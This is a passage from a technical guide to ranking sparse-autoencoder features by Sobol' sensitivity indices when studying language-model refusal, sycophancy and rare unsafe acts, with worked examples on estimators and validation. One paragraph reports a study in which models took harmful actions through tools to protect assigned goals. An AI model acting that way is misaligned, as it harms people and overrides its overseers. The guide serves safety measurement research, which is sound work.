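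*Test, then Route* (2026) guards against this by counting a changed answer only if the two candidate answers together have a probability of at least 0.30. An analyst can record the same sum for every masked run without running the model again. She should not simply drop the runs that fall below the threshold, because the switches in the remaining runs would no longer be independent. If many runs fall below it, it is better to remove fewer features at a time.

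A fixed continuation can be longer than one word. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) takes the log-probability of a whole preferred response and subtracts that of a dispreferred one. Plain probabilities distort the effects of features, since adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Log-probabilities fix this for unlikely continuations but not for near-certain ones. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) gives the example of a rise from 99% to 99.9999%, which takes 9.22 logits but changes the log-probability by only 0.01. Log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, avoid the problem for both unlikely and near-certain continuations.

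The more serious drawback is that one fixed text has to represent a whole behaviour, even though a model can refuse in many ways and comply in many more. Ideally, an analyst would measure the total probability of all harmful continuations up to a given length. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) defines this quantity and points out that two models can both refuse a prompt while differing greatly in this probability.

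A measure that takes little compute is sometimes a good substitute for observing the model's actions. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) first had a model choose between a harmful and a harmless option, then let it act through tools in a sandbox. If $w$ is the probability of the harmful choice, the model took the harmful action with a probability of about $0.034+0.947w$. The agreement may be partly due to the design, because the model had already stated its choice when it acted.

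Steering experiments give less support for using a logit difference in place of free responses. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026), steering towards refusal greatly increased the model's preference for the refusing option in multiple-choice questions, but changed the refusal score of its free responses by −0.13 (interval −0.54 to 0.18). For sycophancy, the free responses became more sycophantic while the multiple-choice measure showed no gain. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) found that the effect on sycophancy carried over to free text, but that steering in either direction lowered refusal there. An analyst who wants to use a logit difference should therefore first generate and read responses for a few dozen feature settings, to check that the logit difference rises and falls with the behaviour in the text.

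Judge models score the text itself, but they make systematic errors. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled only 1,437 of 6,642 responses to harmful requests as harmful, although an automatic judge had flagged them all. Other automatic judges did only slightly better on average than a coin flip on a balanced subset. The sample was hard because it contained only responses that one judge had flagged, and most came from adversarial attacks. But removing forty features at once can distort a model's output, as attacks can, so the result may still be relevant here.

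Some judging errors could also make the wrong features rank too high. In *SARSteer* (2025), a study of steering in audio-language models, a judge wrongly flagged 43 of 500 responses as unsafe and missed 3 unsafe ones. All 43 began with a clear refusal and went on to discuss the topic harmlessly. A feature that controls how fully a model explains its refusals could therefore rank as a feature for harm. A separate fluency score, like the one Morise (2026) used in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, at least identifies the incoherent responses.

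### The random seed as an unlisted input

Judge scores and flags usually depend on sampled text, which can inflate a feature's total index. Suppose a model refuses a borderline request with probability 0.3 whatever the analyst does to its features. The variance of the outcome is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The redraw formula for the total index divides half the average squared difference between two runs by this variance. If the two runs sample their text independently, their outcomes differ with probability 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, and half of that is 0.21. Every feature therefore gets a total index of 1, although none of them affects the outcome.

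Every feature gets this score, although none of them does anything. Their first-order indices are correctly 0, so the result looks like pure interaction.

The error arises because the output depends on an input that the analyst did not list. *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R* (2022) writes such a model as $Y=f(X,X_\varepsilon)$, where $X_\varepsilon$ is a "seed variable" that stands for all the randomness inside the simulator. If the analyst redraws a feature and then samples new text, both the feature and the seed change, so the formula gives their joint total index.

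Let $R$ be the share of the variance that comes from sampling while the features stay fixed. Let $T_i$ and $S_i$ be the indices of the average outcome in each state, here the probability of refusal. Independent sampling then gives

$$T_i^{\text{noisy}}=R+(1-R)\,T_i,\qquad S_i^{\text{noisy}}=(1-R)\,S_i$$

With unlimited runs, the features would stay in the right order, but the differences between their total indices would shrink. Suppose feature A is on half of the time and raises the probability of refusal from 0.2 to 0.4, and no other feature has an effect. Sampling accounts for 0.20 of the total variance of 0.21, so $R$ is 0.95. Feature A gets a total index of 1.00 and every inert feature gets 0.95. With a few hundred runs per feature, estimation error could easily put an inert feature first.

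A judge that samples its answers adds more noise. When *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two judge models score the same responses 50 times, 44.7% of the variance in scores came from the judges' randomness.

The best way to avoid sampling noise, where the behaviour allows it, is to measure a logit difference or the probability of a fixed continuation instead of sampled outputs. The model computes both without sampling any tokens.

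If the analyst has to generate text, she can average several responses in each state. In the example with feature A, averaging 20 responses lowers the index of an inert feature from 0.95 to 0.5, and averaging 200 lowers it to 0.09. She can instead estimate the sampling variance from two responses per state and subtract it from the numerator and denominator of the index, which takes far fewer runs. This removes the bias, but the estimates remain imprecise if $R$ is close to 1.

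Lowering the sampling temperature also reduces noise, but it changes the average outcome too, as Wang (2025) notes in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. Always taking the most likely token can hide a behaviour altogether. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. Its most likely response was harmful for 1.6% of them, but when they sampled 10,000 responses per request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful response.

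The third remedy is to use the same random seed for both runs in a comparison. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, developed this method for comparing different language models and reached the same conclusions with up to 75% fewer samples. Sharing the seed lowers the variance of the difference between the two runs' scores, $Y$ and $Y'$, by $2\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y,Y')$, so it helps whenever the same random numbers tend to produce the same outcome in both runs.

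With a shared seed, redrawing an inert feature changes no tokens, so its index is exactly 0. Feature A would have an index of about 0.24 in the ideal case where, under each seed, the model refuses whenever the probability of refusal exceeds a fixed level.

Shared seeds do not help much with a feature that changes the wording of responses but not the refusal rate. Once one token differs, the two texts diverge and the same random numbers apply to different choices. The outcomes may then be almost independent, which could bring the feature's index close to 1. Identical seeds also do not guarantee identical text, because small numerical differences in the logits can change the sampled token, as *DiFR* (2025) points out. The safest approach is therefore to combine shared seeds with averaging and, as a check, to include a few features known to be inactive on the prompt, whose indices should be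 close to zero.

### One prompt or many

A ranking for one prompt may not hold for another. The analyst can calculate an index for each prompt, or pool the prompts into a single index, and there are several ways to pool.

$V(q)$ is the variance of the score on prompt $q$ as the features vary, and $D_i(q)$ is half the average squared change in the score when feature $i$ alone is redrawn. The total index of feature $i$ on that prompt is $D_i(q)/V(q)$. In a hypothetical example with two prompts, the refusal score on a harmful request averages +6 logits with a variance of 4, and features A and B have total indices of 0.9 and 0.1. On a harmless request, the score averages −6 logits with a variance of 0.04, and the indices are reversed.

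| Way of pooling | Index of A | Index of B |
|---|---|---|
| Average the two prompts' indices | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Average $D_i(q)$, then divide by the average of $V(q)$ | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Average $D_i(q)$, then divide by the variance over features and prompts together | 0.047 | 0.006 |

Averaging the indices gives the harmless request as much weight as the harmful one, even though the features hardly affect the response to it. The average is also unstable, because a small error in a variance near zero can change an index a lot. Dividing a feature's average contribution to the variance by the average total variance is usually better, and gives more weight to prompts on which the behaviour changes more.

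The last row treats the prompt as another random input. Its denominator follows from the law of total variance, which Wang uses to separate the noise in model evaluations:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)=E_q[V(q)]+\mathrm{Var}_q\big(E[Y\mid q]\big)$$

In the example, the average variance within a prompt is 2.02 and the variance between prompts is 36. Pooling the prompts keeps the features in the same order as in the second row but makes every index about 19 times smaller. A low pooled index may therefore mean only that the prompts were very different. The scores of Guo and colleagues could be low for the same reason, because they divide by the variance of the logit margin across prompts.

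When the prompt counts as an input, a feature that raises refusal on harmful requests and lowers it equally on harmless ones has a first-order index of zero, as under the exclusive-or rule. Harmful and harmless requests are therefore worth analysing separately.

Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewording of a single request can change the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude, so each request should appear in several wordings. If the analyst publishes $D_i(q)$ and $V(q)$ for every prompt, readers can pool the results however they like.

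### When the unsafe act is rare

Suppose a model commits an unsafe act only when two features both exceed 0.9, and the analyst varies each feature independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The act is recorded as a flag, which is 1 if it occurs and 0 if it doesn't. It occurs in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of runs, so the variance of the flag is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. The probability of the act is 10% when the first feature is above 0.9 and zero otherwise. The variance of this probability across values of the first feature is 0.0009, and the same holds for the second, so each feature has a first-order index of about 0.09. Their interaction accounts for the remaining 0.82, so each total index is 0.91.

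Turning up either feature from 0 to 1 while the other stays at 0 never triggers the act. Varying both at random triggers it, but only about ten times in 1,000 samples. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* gives the rule that estimating a probability of $10^{-r}$ to within 10% takes about $10^{r+2}$ samples, which is 10,000 here. If the act needed three features above 0.9 instead of two, its rate would be 0.1%, and there would be a 37% chance that it never occurred in 1,000 samples.

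Ten events are too few for accurate indices, but they may be enough to identify the features. Both relevant features exceed 0.9 in all ten events, whereas an irrelevant feature would do so with probability $10^{-10}$. Spear and Hornberger introduced this kind of comparison in environmental science in 1980, under the name regional sensitivity analysis. They compared each input's distribution in runs with the critical outcome against its distribution in the other runs, and measured the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, according to *Target and Conditional Sensitivity Analysis with Emphasis on Dependence Measures* (Raguet and Marrel, 2018). In this example the gap is 0.91 for both features.

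On/off switches provide weaker evidence. If each feature is kept with probability 1/2, an irrelevant feature has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being on in all ten events, so a list of 1,000 candidates would contain about one such feature by chance. The comparison also tests each feature separately, so, like first-order indices, it can't detect either feature of an exclusive-or rule.

A continuous score can make the search easier than a flag that records only whether the unsafe act happened. If the log-probability of the act rises as the features approach their thresholds, the analyst can see the trend even in runs where the act never happens.

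### Analysis aimed at a threshold

Raguet and Marrel distinguish two kinds of sensitivity analysis for a critical outcome. Target sensitivity analysis identifies which inputs determine whether the outcome occurs. Conditional sensitivity analysis identifies which inputs matter within the runs where it does occur.

In target analysis, the analyst chooses a threshold $t$ and replaces the score $Y$ with a flag that is 1 when $Y>t$ and 0 otherwise. The usual formulas then give target Sobol' indices, which *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) traces to Li and colleagues. The denominator of these indices is the variance of the flag, $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that $Y>t$.

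The resulting ranking can differ greatly from an ordinary one. Suppose features A, B and C vary uniformly between 0 and 1, and a harm score equals $4C$, plus 6 if A and B both exceed 0.9. Responses that score above 5 count as unsafe.

| Feature | Ordinary total index | Target total index | Total index among unsafe responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.19 | 0.91 | 0 |
| B | 0.19 | 0.91 | 0 |
| C | 0.79 | 0 | 1 |

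Feature C causes most of the variation in the score. It determines how harmful an unsafe response is but never makes a response unsafe. An analyst who wants to prevent unsafe responses should look at A and B, which the ordinary index ranks last.

Runs that produced the unsafe act are enough to estimate first-order target indices, if its overall probability is known:

$$S_i^{\text{target}}=\frac{p}{1-p}\,\mathrm{Var}\!\left(\frac{g_i(X_i)}{h_i(X_i)}\right)$$

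Here $h_i$ is the density from which the analyst drew feature $i$, and $g_i$ is its density among the unsafe runs. In the example, the ratio $g_i/h_i$ for feature A is 10 when the feature is above 0.9 and 0 when it is below, so the ratio's variance is 9, and 9 × 0.01/0.99 gives 0.09 again. For a switch that is on half of the time overall and in a fraction $a$ of the unsafe runs, the ratio's variance is $(2a-1)^2$. Total indices are harder to compute this way because they require the joint density of all the other features among the unsafe runs.

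The analyst can get the unsafe runs from a method designed to produce them. Angell and colleagues estimate the probability of harmful text by steering the model to make such text more common, then reweighting each response by how likely the unsteered model was to write it. This needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. When setting features at random, the analyst can likewise draw high values more often and correct for it with weights.

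Multilevel splitting reaches a rare event in stages, keeping the runs that come closest and varying them further. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies it to activations in transformers of one to four layers, to estimate how often a particular token becomes the top prediction. The probabilities range from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-9}$. The method needs a score that shows how close each run came to the event, which a yes/no flag can't provide.

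Variance also depends on the absolute size of a change, which is a drawback when the worst case matters. Suppose one feature raises the probability of an unsafe act from 40% to 50% on one prompt, and another raises it from one in a million to one in a thousand on a second prompt. The squared change is 10,000 times larger for the first feature, although the second makes the act a thousand times more likely. A model that answers millions of requests could commit the unsafe act every day, even at the second prompt's rate. The ranking reverses on a log scale, so the analyst should decide in advance whether she cares more about absolute or relative risk.

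Other measures do not use variance. Quantile-based indices measure how inputs affect, for example, the 99th percentile of a harm score, but Raguet and Marrel consider them difficult to estimate and harder to interpret than the sensitivity of an event's occurrence. *Density modification based reliability sensitivity analysis* (2012) changes the distribution of one input and uses existing runs to estimate the effect on the probability of failure. In the two-threshold example, doubling the chance that one feature exceeds 0.9 doubles the rate of the unsafe act to 2%. The method suits an analyst who expects a feature to be active more often in deployment than in testing.

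Distribution-based measures compare the full distribution of outputs with and without a change in an input. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) does this for the words of a prompt, treating the model's response as random. Applied to features, such a measure could detect a feature that makes responses more erratic without changing their average score. It would also pick up harmless changes in style unless the analyst restricted the comparison to differences relevant to safety.

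## Estimating the indices and testing the ranking

After choosing the features, the perturbation distribution and the behaviour measure, the analyst can estimate the indices by running the model with random feature settings. The standard method needs two tables of random settings, plus one more table for each feature.

### The two-matrix design

For $d$ features and a sample size of $N$, the steps are:

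1. Draw a matrix $P$ with $N$ rows and $d$ columns, in which each row is one random setting of all the features. Draw a second matrix $Q$ of the same size independently.
2. For each feature $i$, copy $P$ and replace column $i$ with column $i$ of $Q$. Call this hybrid matrix $P^{(i)}$.
3. Run the model once for every row of $P$, of $Q$ and of the $d$ hybrids, which takes $N(d+2)$ evaluations.
4. Estimate $\mathrm{Var}(Y)$ from the $2N$ scores for $P$ and $Q$.
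5. Compute both indices for each feature:

$$\hat S_i=\frac{\frac1N\sum_{v=1}^{N} f(Q)_v\big[f(P^{(i)})_v-f(P)_v\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)},\qquad \hat T_i=\frac{\frac1{2N}\sum_{v=1}^{N}\big[f(P)_v-f(P^{(i)})_v\big]^2}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

Here $f(P)_v$ is the score for row $v$ of $P$. Puy and colleagues use this pair of estimators by default in their software. They call the matrices A and B, but we call them P and Q to avoid confusion with the features A and B.

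The total index uses rows of $P$ and $P^{(i)}$, which differ only in feature $i$, so its estimator is the redraw formula from earlier. The first-order index uses rows of $Q$ and $P^{(i)}$, which share only feature $i$, so any covariance between their scores must come from that feature and equals the variance it explains by itself.

With on/off switches and a keep probability of 1/2, about half of the rows in each hybrid are identical to the corresponding rows of $P$. If the behaviour measure involves no random sampling, the analyst can reuse the scores for those rows of $P$ and skip nearly half of the runs.

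### A run by hand

This example reuses $Y=(A\text{ or }B)+0.5\,C$ from earlier, where each feature is on with probability 1/2, and sets $N=4$. The code 110 means A and B are on and C is off. Each cell gives a state and its score.

| Row | $P$ | $Q$ | $P$ with A from $Q$ | $P$ with B from $Q$ | $P$ with C from $Q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110: 1.0 | 001: 0.5 | 010: 1.0 | 100: 1.0 | 111: 1.5 |
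| 2 | 101: 1.5 | 010: 1.0 | 001: 0.5 | 111: 1.5 | 100: 1.0 |
| 3 | 011: 1.5 | 100: 1.0 | 111: 1.5 | 001: 0.5 | 010: 1.0 |
| 4 | 000: 0.0 | 111: 1.5 | 100: 1.0 | 010: 1.0 | 001: 0.5 |

The eight scores for $P$ and $Q$ have a mean of 1 and squared deviations that sum to 2, so the estimated variance is 2/7, or 0.286.

Redrawing A changes the score by 0, −1, 0 and +1 in the four rows. The squares sum to 2, and dividing by $2N=8$ gives 0.25, so A's total index is 0.25/0.286 = 0.88. For the first-order index, the analyst multiplies each change by the score for $Q$ in the same row and adds the products, which gives 0 − 1.0 + 0 + 1.5 = 0.5. Dividing by $N=4$ and then by 0.286 gives 0.44.

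| Feature | First-order, estimated | First-order, exact | Total, estimated | Total, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.25 |

Four rows are enough here to rank the features correctly by total index, but the estimated indices are far from their true values. From the estimates, C seems to act only through interactions, although it takes part in none.

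### Choosing the estimator and the sample

Many formulas for the total index converge to the same value as the sample grows but differ in small samples. *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis* (2020) found the squared-difference formula above to be among the most accurate, both for ranking inputs and for estimating their total indices. It recommends several older formulas only for finding the most important inputs when there are fewer than ten.

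The teaching note *Saltelli Algorithm* shows one of the older formulas, which averages the products $f(P)_v\,f(P^{(i)})_v$ and subtracts the squared mean. This estimates the variance explained by all the other features, so the total index is 1 minus that variance divided by $\mathrm{Var}(Y)$. If the run above had included a fourth feature with no effect, its hybrid scores would equal those for $P$, and the squared-difference formula would give an index of exactly 0. The product formula would give an explained variance of 1.375 − 1 = 0.375, which is more than the estimated total variance of 0.286, so the index would be −0.31.

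Spreading the settings evenly with a quasi-random Sobol' sequence also helps. Puy and colleagues consider these sequences the safest choice for a function of unknown behaviour, although random draws may do better when interactions among many inputs are important. The analyst converts the sequence to on/off switches by turning a feature on whenever its number in the sequence is below the keep probability.

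She should draw one sequence with $2d$ columns and split it into $P$ and $Q$. The first rows may still be useless. In an example from Puy and colleagues with four inputs and five rows, $P$ and $Q$ are identical in the first three rows, so the hybrids there contain no changes. Scrambling the sequence, which randomises it but keeps its even spread, avoids this.

No single value of $N$ suits every analysis. In a 2021 study of image classifiers, Fel and colleagues took the ranking from 10,000 runs as a reference and measured how closely rankings from fewer runs agreed with it. With 49 image regions, the rank correlation was 0.8 after 1,000 runs ($N$ of about 20) and 0.97 after 7,000 ($N$ of about 137). Because the reference came from the same method, this agreement shows only that the estimate has settled, not that the ranking is useful.

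Lo Piano and colleagues found that designs with two matrices work better than designs with more, and that using more of the runs on the most important inputs improves the estimates.

### Uncertainty in the ranks

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty without further model runs. The analyst draws $N$ row numbers at random with replacement, and for each one takes that row's scores from $P$, $Q$ and every hybrid. She then recomputes all the indices and ranks the features again. After perhaps 1,000 repetitions, she can report 95% intervals for each feature's index and rank, and how often the feature was in the top ten.

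Intervals for the individual indices can mislead about the ranking. All the total indices use the same scores for $P$ and the same variance, so their errors tend to move together. Two features may therefore have overlapping intervals even though one outranks the other in nearly every resample. Counting the resamples in which one feature outranks the other is a better test of their order.

If the ranking is meant to apply to new prompts, the analyst should resample the prompts too. Otherwise the intervals do not reflect how the order might change with other prompts. The rows of a quasi-random sample are not independent, so the bootstrap is only approximate. Repeating the analysis with several separately scrambled sequences is more reliable.

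### Signs of a bad estimate

| Sign | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Negative first-order index | Sampling error around a true value near zero | Treat its size as a rough guide to the error in the other first-order indices |
| Negative total index | A product formula | Use the squared-difference formula |
| Total index below the first-order index | Sampling error if the gap is small, a coding mistake or dependent switches if it is large | Increase $N$, then check the hybrids and the switches |
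| Ranks that change as $N$ grows | Too few rows, or a few rows with very large changes | Check how much of each index comes from its largest squared differences |
| Many tied features | Features with no effect, interchangeable features, or a coarse behaviour measure | Report the tied features as a group |

If the analyst builds the hybrids the wrong way round, copying $Q$ and taking only column $i$ from $P$, the formula for the total index returns $1-S_i$. The least important features then rank first, with values close to 1. She can catch this mistake before running the language model by testing the code on a function with known indices. Puy and colleagues include six such functions in their software.

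A small sample can miss a rare effect altogether, so a feature with an estimated index of exactly zero may still influence behaviour. One or two rare rows can also overstate a feature's influence and put it at the top of the ranking. Both problems are likely when the behaviour measure records a rare unsafe act.

Some features, such as A and B in the example, have equal true indices because they play the same role. No number of runs will separate them, and any order between them in a published list would be arbitrary.

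### Getting the indices from a regression

In the two-matrix design, each hybrid run helps estimate only one feature's total index, whereas a regression on random coalitions, like the pairwise model in the pilot test, uses every run for every feature.

The model's terms for single features and pairs need to be orthonormal, meaning that each has a variance of 1 and no two are correlated. If feature $i$ has a switch $X_i$ that is on with probability $p$, the right variable is

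$$\varphi_i=\frac{X_i-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

The products $\varphi_i\varphi_j$ are then orthonormal too, provided the switches are independent. The analyst fits

$$Y\approx c_0+\sum_i c_i\varphi_i+\sum_{i<j}c_{ij}\varphi_i\varphi_j$$

and reads off the indices. Each squared coefficient is the variance of its term, so the total index is the sum of all the squared coefficients that involve the feature, divided by the output variance:

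$$S_i=\frac{c_i^2}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)},\qquad T_i\approx\frac{c_i^2+\sum_{j\neq i}c_{ij}^2}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

With $p=1/2$, the worked example is $Y=1+0.25\,\varphi_A+0.25\,\varphi_B+0.25\,\varphi_C-0.25\,\varphi_A\varphi_B$. Two of these terms contain A, so its total index is (1/16 + 1/16)/(1/4) = 0.5, as before.

The formula for $T_i$ follows from the mathematics and is not a published finding about SAE features. Ma, Mei and Sala used their fitted models to predict scores and did not report total indices. Anyone with the same kind of data could compute the indices without running the language model again.

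Many regressions use the 0/1 switches directly, and squaring those coefficients gives wrong answers. If $b_i$ and $b_{ij}$ are the coefficients for 0/1 switches, the conversion is

$$c_i=\sqrt{p(1-p)}\,\Big(b_i+p\sum_{j\neq i}b_{ij}\Big),\qquad c_{ij}=p(1-p)\,b_{ij}$$

In the example, $b_A=1$ and $b_{AB}=-1$. With $p=1/2$, this gives $c_A=0.5\times(1-0.5)=0.25$, which is correct.

Estimation error also inflates the indices, because the coefficients are squared. With 16 features there are 137 coefficients, and each feature appears in 16 of them. If the model leaves 5% of the variance unexplained, fitting it to 256 coalitions adds roughly 0.007 to each total index. With 160 coalitions the excess is about 0.036, enough to reorder the weaker features. Subtracting each coefficient's squared standard error before summing removes most of this excess.

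The pairwise model cannot detect interactions among three or more features. Suppose again that a model refuses if at least two of three features are present. Written with the $\varphi$ variables, this rule has three single terms, no pair terms and one three-way term. The regression therefore gives each feature a total index of 0.25 instead of 0.5 and shows no interactions. The only sign of the missing term is that a quarter of the variance in held-out coalitions is unexplained. Leaving out the higher-order terms can lower any total index by at most this unexplained share, the pairwise SAE Additivity Residual.

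### Rankings of concepts inside classifiers

The three studies that ranked concepts inside classifiers by total Sobol' index used non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) to find the concepts. NMF is an older method related to the SAE, and it approximates a set of activations as sums of a few patterns, none with a negative strength. To estimate the indices, each study multiplied the concepts' strengths by random numbers between 0 and 1.

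| Study | Networks | Concepts | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CRAFT*, 2022 | ResNet50V2 (images) | 25 | TCAV, which uses gradients |
| *COCKATIEL*, 2023 | RoBERTa (text) | 10 or 20 | Random and reversed order |
| *FACE*, 2025 | ResNet-34 and MobileNetV2 (images) | 25 | Other ways of finding concepts |

All three test their rankings with deletion and insertion curves. For a deletion curve, the experimenter removes concepts in order of importance, starting with the most important, and records the output after each removal. The faster the output falls, the better the ranking. For an insertion curve, the experimenter starts with every concept removed and restores them in the same order, so a faster rise is better.

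In tests on 100,000 images, repeated with five random seeds, *CRAFT* reports steeper curves for the Sobol' ranking than for the TCAV ranking. The advantage remained when three other methods of finding concepts replaced NMF. This is reasonable evidence against using TCAV's gradients to rank concepts, but it does not show that varying concepts jointly works better than removing them one at a time.

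*COCKATIEL* applies the method to a RoBERTa model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. On ten sets of 10,000 reviews, the Sobol' order did better than a random order and much better than its reverse, though almost any sensible ranking would pass this test.

*FACE* keeps the Sobol' ranking but changes how it finds the concepts, adding a penalty to the factorisation for changing the classifier's predictions. Compared with *CRAFT*, this raised the deletion score on ImageNet photographs from 0.752 to 0.891 for ResNet-34 and from 0.646 to 0.882 for MobileNetV2. Higher is better here because the score measures the area above the curve. Other studies measure the area below it, so readers have to check the convention before comparing scores.

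*FACE* reports that the classifier was right on every train image when given the original activations, but on only 40% of them when given *CRAFT* reconstructions of those activations. This matters for ranking SAE features too, because a ranking computed on such reconstructions describes a network that behaves differently from the original, which is another reason to subtract features from the original activation.

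### When removing one concept at a time is enough

Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, treated these rankings as special cases of one framework and compared eight ways of scoring concepts. On ResNet50, the scores became more faithful to the network towards its last layers. At the penultimate layer they could prove which methods are best, because everything after it is linear:

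$$y=b+\sum_i u_iw_i$$

Here $u_i$ is the strength of concept $i$ and $w_i$ is its effect on the class score per unit of strength. Removing concept $i$ lowers the score by exactly $u_iw_i$, whether or not other concepts have been removed. The best order for deletion or insertion therefore runs from the largest $u_iw_i$ to the smallest. One-at-a-time removal, gradient times input, integrated gradients, and RISE, which averages the score over random masks that keep the concept, all give this order.

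Sobol' indices are not on the list of optimal methods because, in a linear layer, a concept's total index is proportional to $(u_iw_i)^2$, which loses the sign of the concept's contribution. Suppose three concepts contribute 3, 2 and −2.5 to a class score of 2.5. Deleting them from largest contribution to smallest takes the score to −0.5, then −2.5, then 0. The Sobol' order deletes the −2.5 concept second, which raises the score from −0.5 to 2.0. If no concept had a negative contribution, the Sobol' order would also be optimal.

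For 25 concepts and $N=32$, the sample size Fel and colleagues used, the two-matrix design takes 864 runs, and removal takes 26. In the penultimate layer, the extra 838 runs cannot improve the ranking. *FACE* works at that layer, and *COCKATIEL* works inside the small classification head at the end of the network. Their results are therefore weak evidence about features in the middle of a language model, where much more nonlinear computation follows.

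A 2021 study by Fel and colleagues directly compared Sobol' indices with one-at-a-time removal, but for parts of the input rather than internal features. It used a deletion score, where lower is better, and the results depended on the kind of input.

| Classifier | One-at-a-time removal | Total index | Total index with sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50V2, image regions | 0.350 | 0.121 | 0.145 |
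| BERT, words in a review | 0.531 | 0.662 | 0.598 |
| LSTM, words in a review | 0.440 | 0.523 | 0.461 |

One-at-a-time removal did worse on images than deleting regions at random, which scored 0.235, but it was the best method tested on text. Fel and colleagues attribute the text result to their masks, which removed half of the words on average, often including those that decided the sentiment. With masks that removed only about 5% of the words, the score for BERT improved to 0.527, about the same as one-at-a-time removal. This is consistent with the mathematics, because the two rankings converge as the keep probability approaches 1.

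The signed version in the last column multiplies the total index by the sign of the ordinary removal effect. This can fail for redundant features. In the "A or B" example, removing A from the normal run changes nothing, so the sign and the product are both 0, and the result of the variance-based analysis is lost. Using the sign of the average effect over all the sampled states avoids the problem.

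### Testing a ranking of features

Precisely estimated indices can still produce a ranking that doesn't suit the analyst's purpose, so she should test the ranking against one-at-a-time ablation and restoration, and against a random order. The results can differ even in the three-feature example, where the total index orders the features A, B, C and ablation orders them C, A, B.

| Test | Ranking by total index | Ranking by ablation |
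|---|---|---|
| Score after deleting 1, 2 and 3 features | 1.5, 0.5, 0 | 1.0, 1.0, 0 |
| Score after inserting 1, 2 and 3 features | 1.0, 1.0, 1.5 | 0.5, 1.5, 1.5 |
| Correlation with the drop in score, one feature removed | −1 | +1 |
| Correlation with the drop in score, two features removed | +1 | −1 |

The two deletion curves have exactly the same area, and so do the two insertion curves, but the curves show that ablation gives the better choice for removing one feature and the total index for removing two. Reporting only the areas would hide this difference, so the analyst should show the whole curve and compare the rankings at the number of features she plans to edit.

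Deletion curves also reward damage of any kind, including incoherence, so the analyst should plot a fluency measure on the same axis.

#### Predicting held-out coalitions

The last two rows of the table use a test that Fel and colleagues adapted to concepts in 2023. The experimenter removes random sets of features of a fixed size, adds up their importance scores, and correlates the sums with the drop in output. In the example, the ablation scores predict the drops perfectly when one feature is removed but rank them in exactly the wrong order when two are, while the total index ranks them in exactly the wrong order for one feature and predicts them perfectly for two.

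This test covers many more states than a deletion curve, which follows a single path from the full set to the empty one. The test must use coalitions that were not used to estimate the ranking, and it is worth repeating at several set sizes. Total indices are squares, so for real features the analyst should first take the square root of each index and give it the sign of the average effect. A fitted regression model needs no conversion because it predicts each coalition's score directly.

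#### Recovering a known mechanism

The ranking can also be tested by checking whether it identifies components that researchers already know to be important. For attention heads, the name-completion task in GPT-2 small is a natural choice. If a variance-based ranking identifies the backup heads no better than Gong and colleagues' two rounds of ablation did, the extra runs it needs are not justified on this task.

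Researchers found the name-completion circuit largely by intervening on a few components at a time, so their account may omit components that matter only in combination. A small network built to follow a known rule avoids this problem because its exact indices are available, but it may not resemble a language model.

#### Stability

The ranking should also stay stable under changes that ought not to affect it, such as a new random seed for the masks or a different set of prompts. Repeating the analysis with new seeds shows how much the ranking varies from sampling error. To check the effect of the prompts, the analyst can split them into two halves, rank the features on each half, and count how many of the top ten appear in both lists. If few do, the ranking reflects the particular prompts rather than the behaviour in general.

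Dictionaries are harder to compare, because feature 500 in one SAE has no relation to feature 500 in another. Fel and colleagues faced the same problem with image concepts, so they extracted concepts from different subsets of the images, matched each concept to its closest counterpart, and measured how similar the matched directions were. Across three networks, NMF had instability scores between 0.14 and 0.17, where lower is better. Principal component analysis, a standard way of finding directions of high variance, scored between 0.38 and 0.43. The method of finding concepts can therefore make a ranking unstable, apart from any error in estimating the indices.

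The analyst can match features in the same way between two SAEs trained with different seeds, then compare the ranks of the matched features. If some top features have no match, as Delisle and Tan found in GPT-2, she can remove each dictionary's top ten features on the same prompts and compare the effects on behaviour. Similar effects would suggest that both sets of features are part of the same mechanism, which the two dictionaries divide differently.

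## What the analysis costs and how to reduce it

The two-matrix design takes $N(d+2)$ evaluations for $d$ features, so the number of evaluations grows linearly with $d$. With $N=1{,}000$, a dictionary of 16,384 features needs about 16.4 million evaluations for one prompt, while a list of 50 features needs 52,000. Most of the reduction therefore comes from shortening the list before the main analysis, but each way of shortening it can lose certain interactions.

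### The cost of a whole dictionary

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reports that scoring a modified Llama-3.1-8B on 120 multiple-choice questions took about 1.7 seconds on one Nvidia H100 GPU, or 0.014 seconds per question. The table uses that speed to estimate roughly how many hours three designs would take.

| Design | Evaluations, one prompt | Evaluations, 100 prompts | GPU time, 100 prompts |
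|---|---|---|---|
| Two-matrix, 16,384 features | 16.4 million | 1.6 billion | 9 months |
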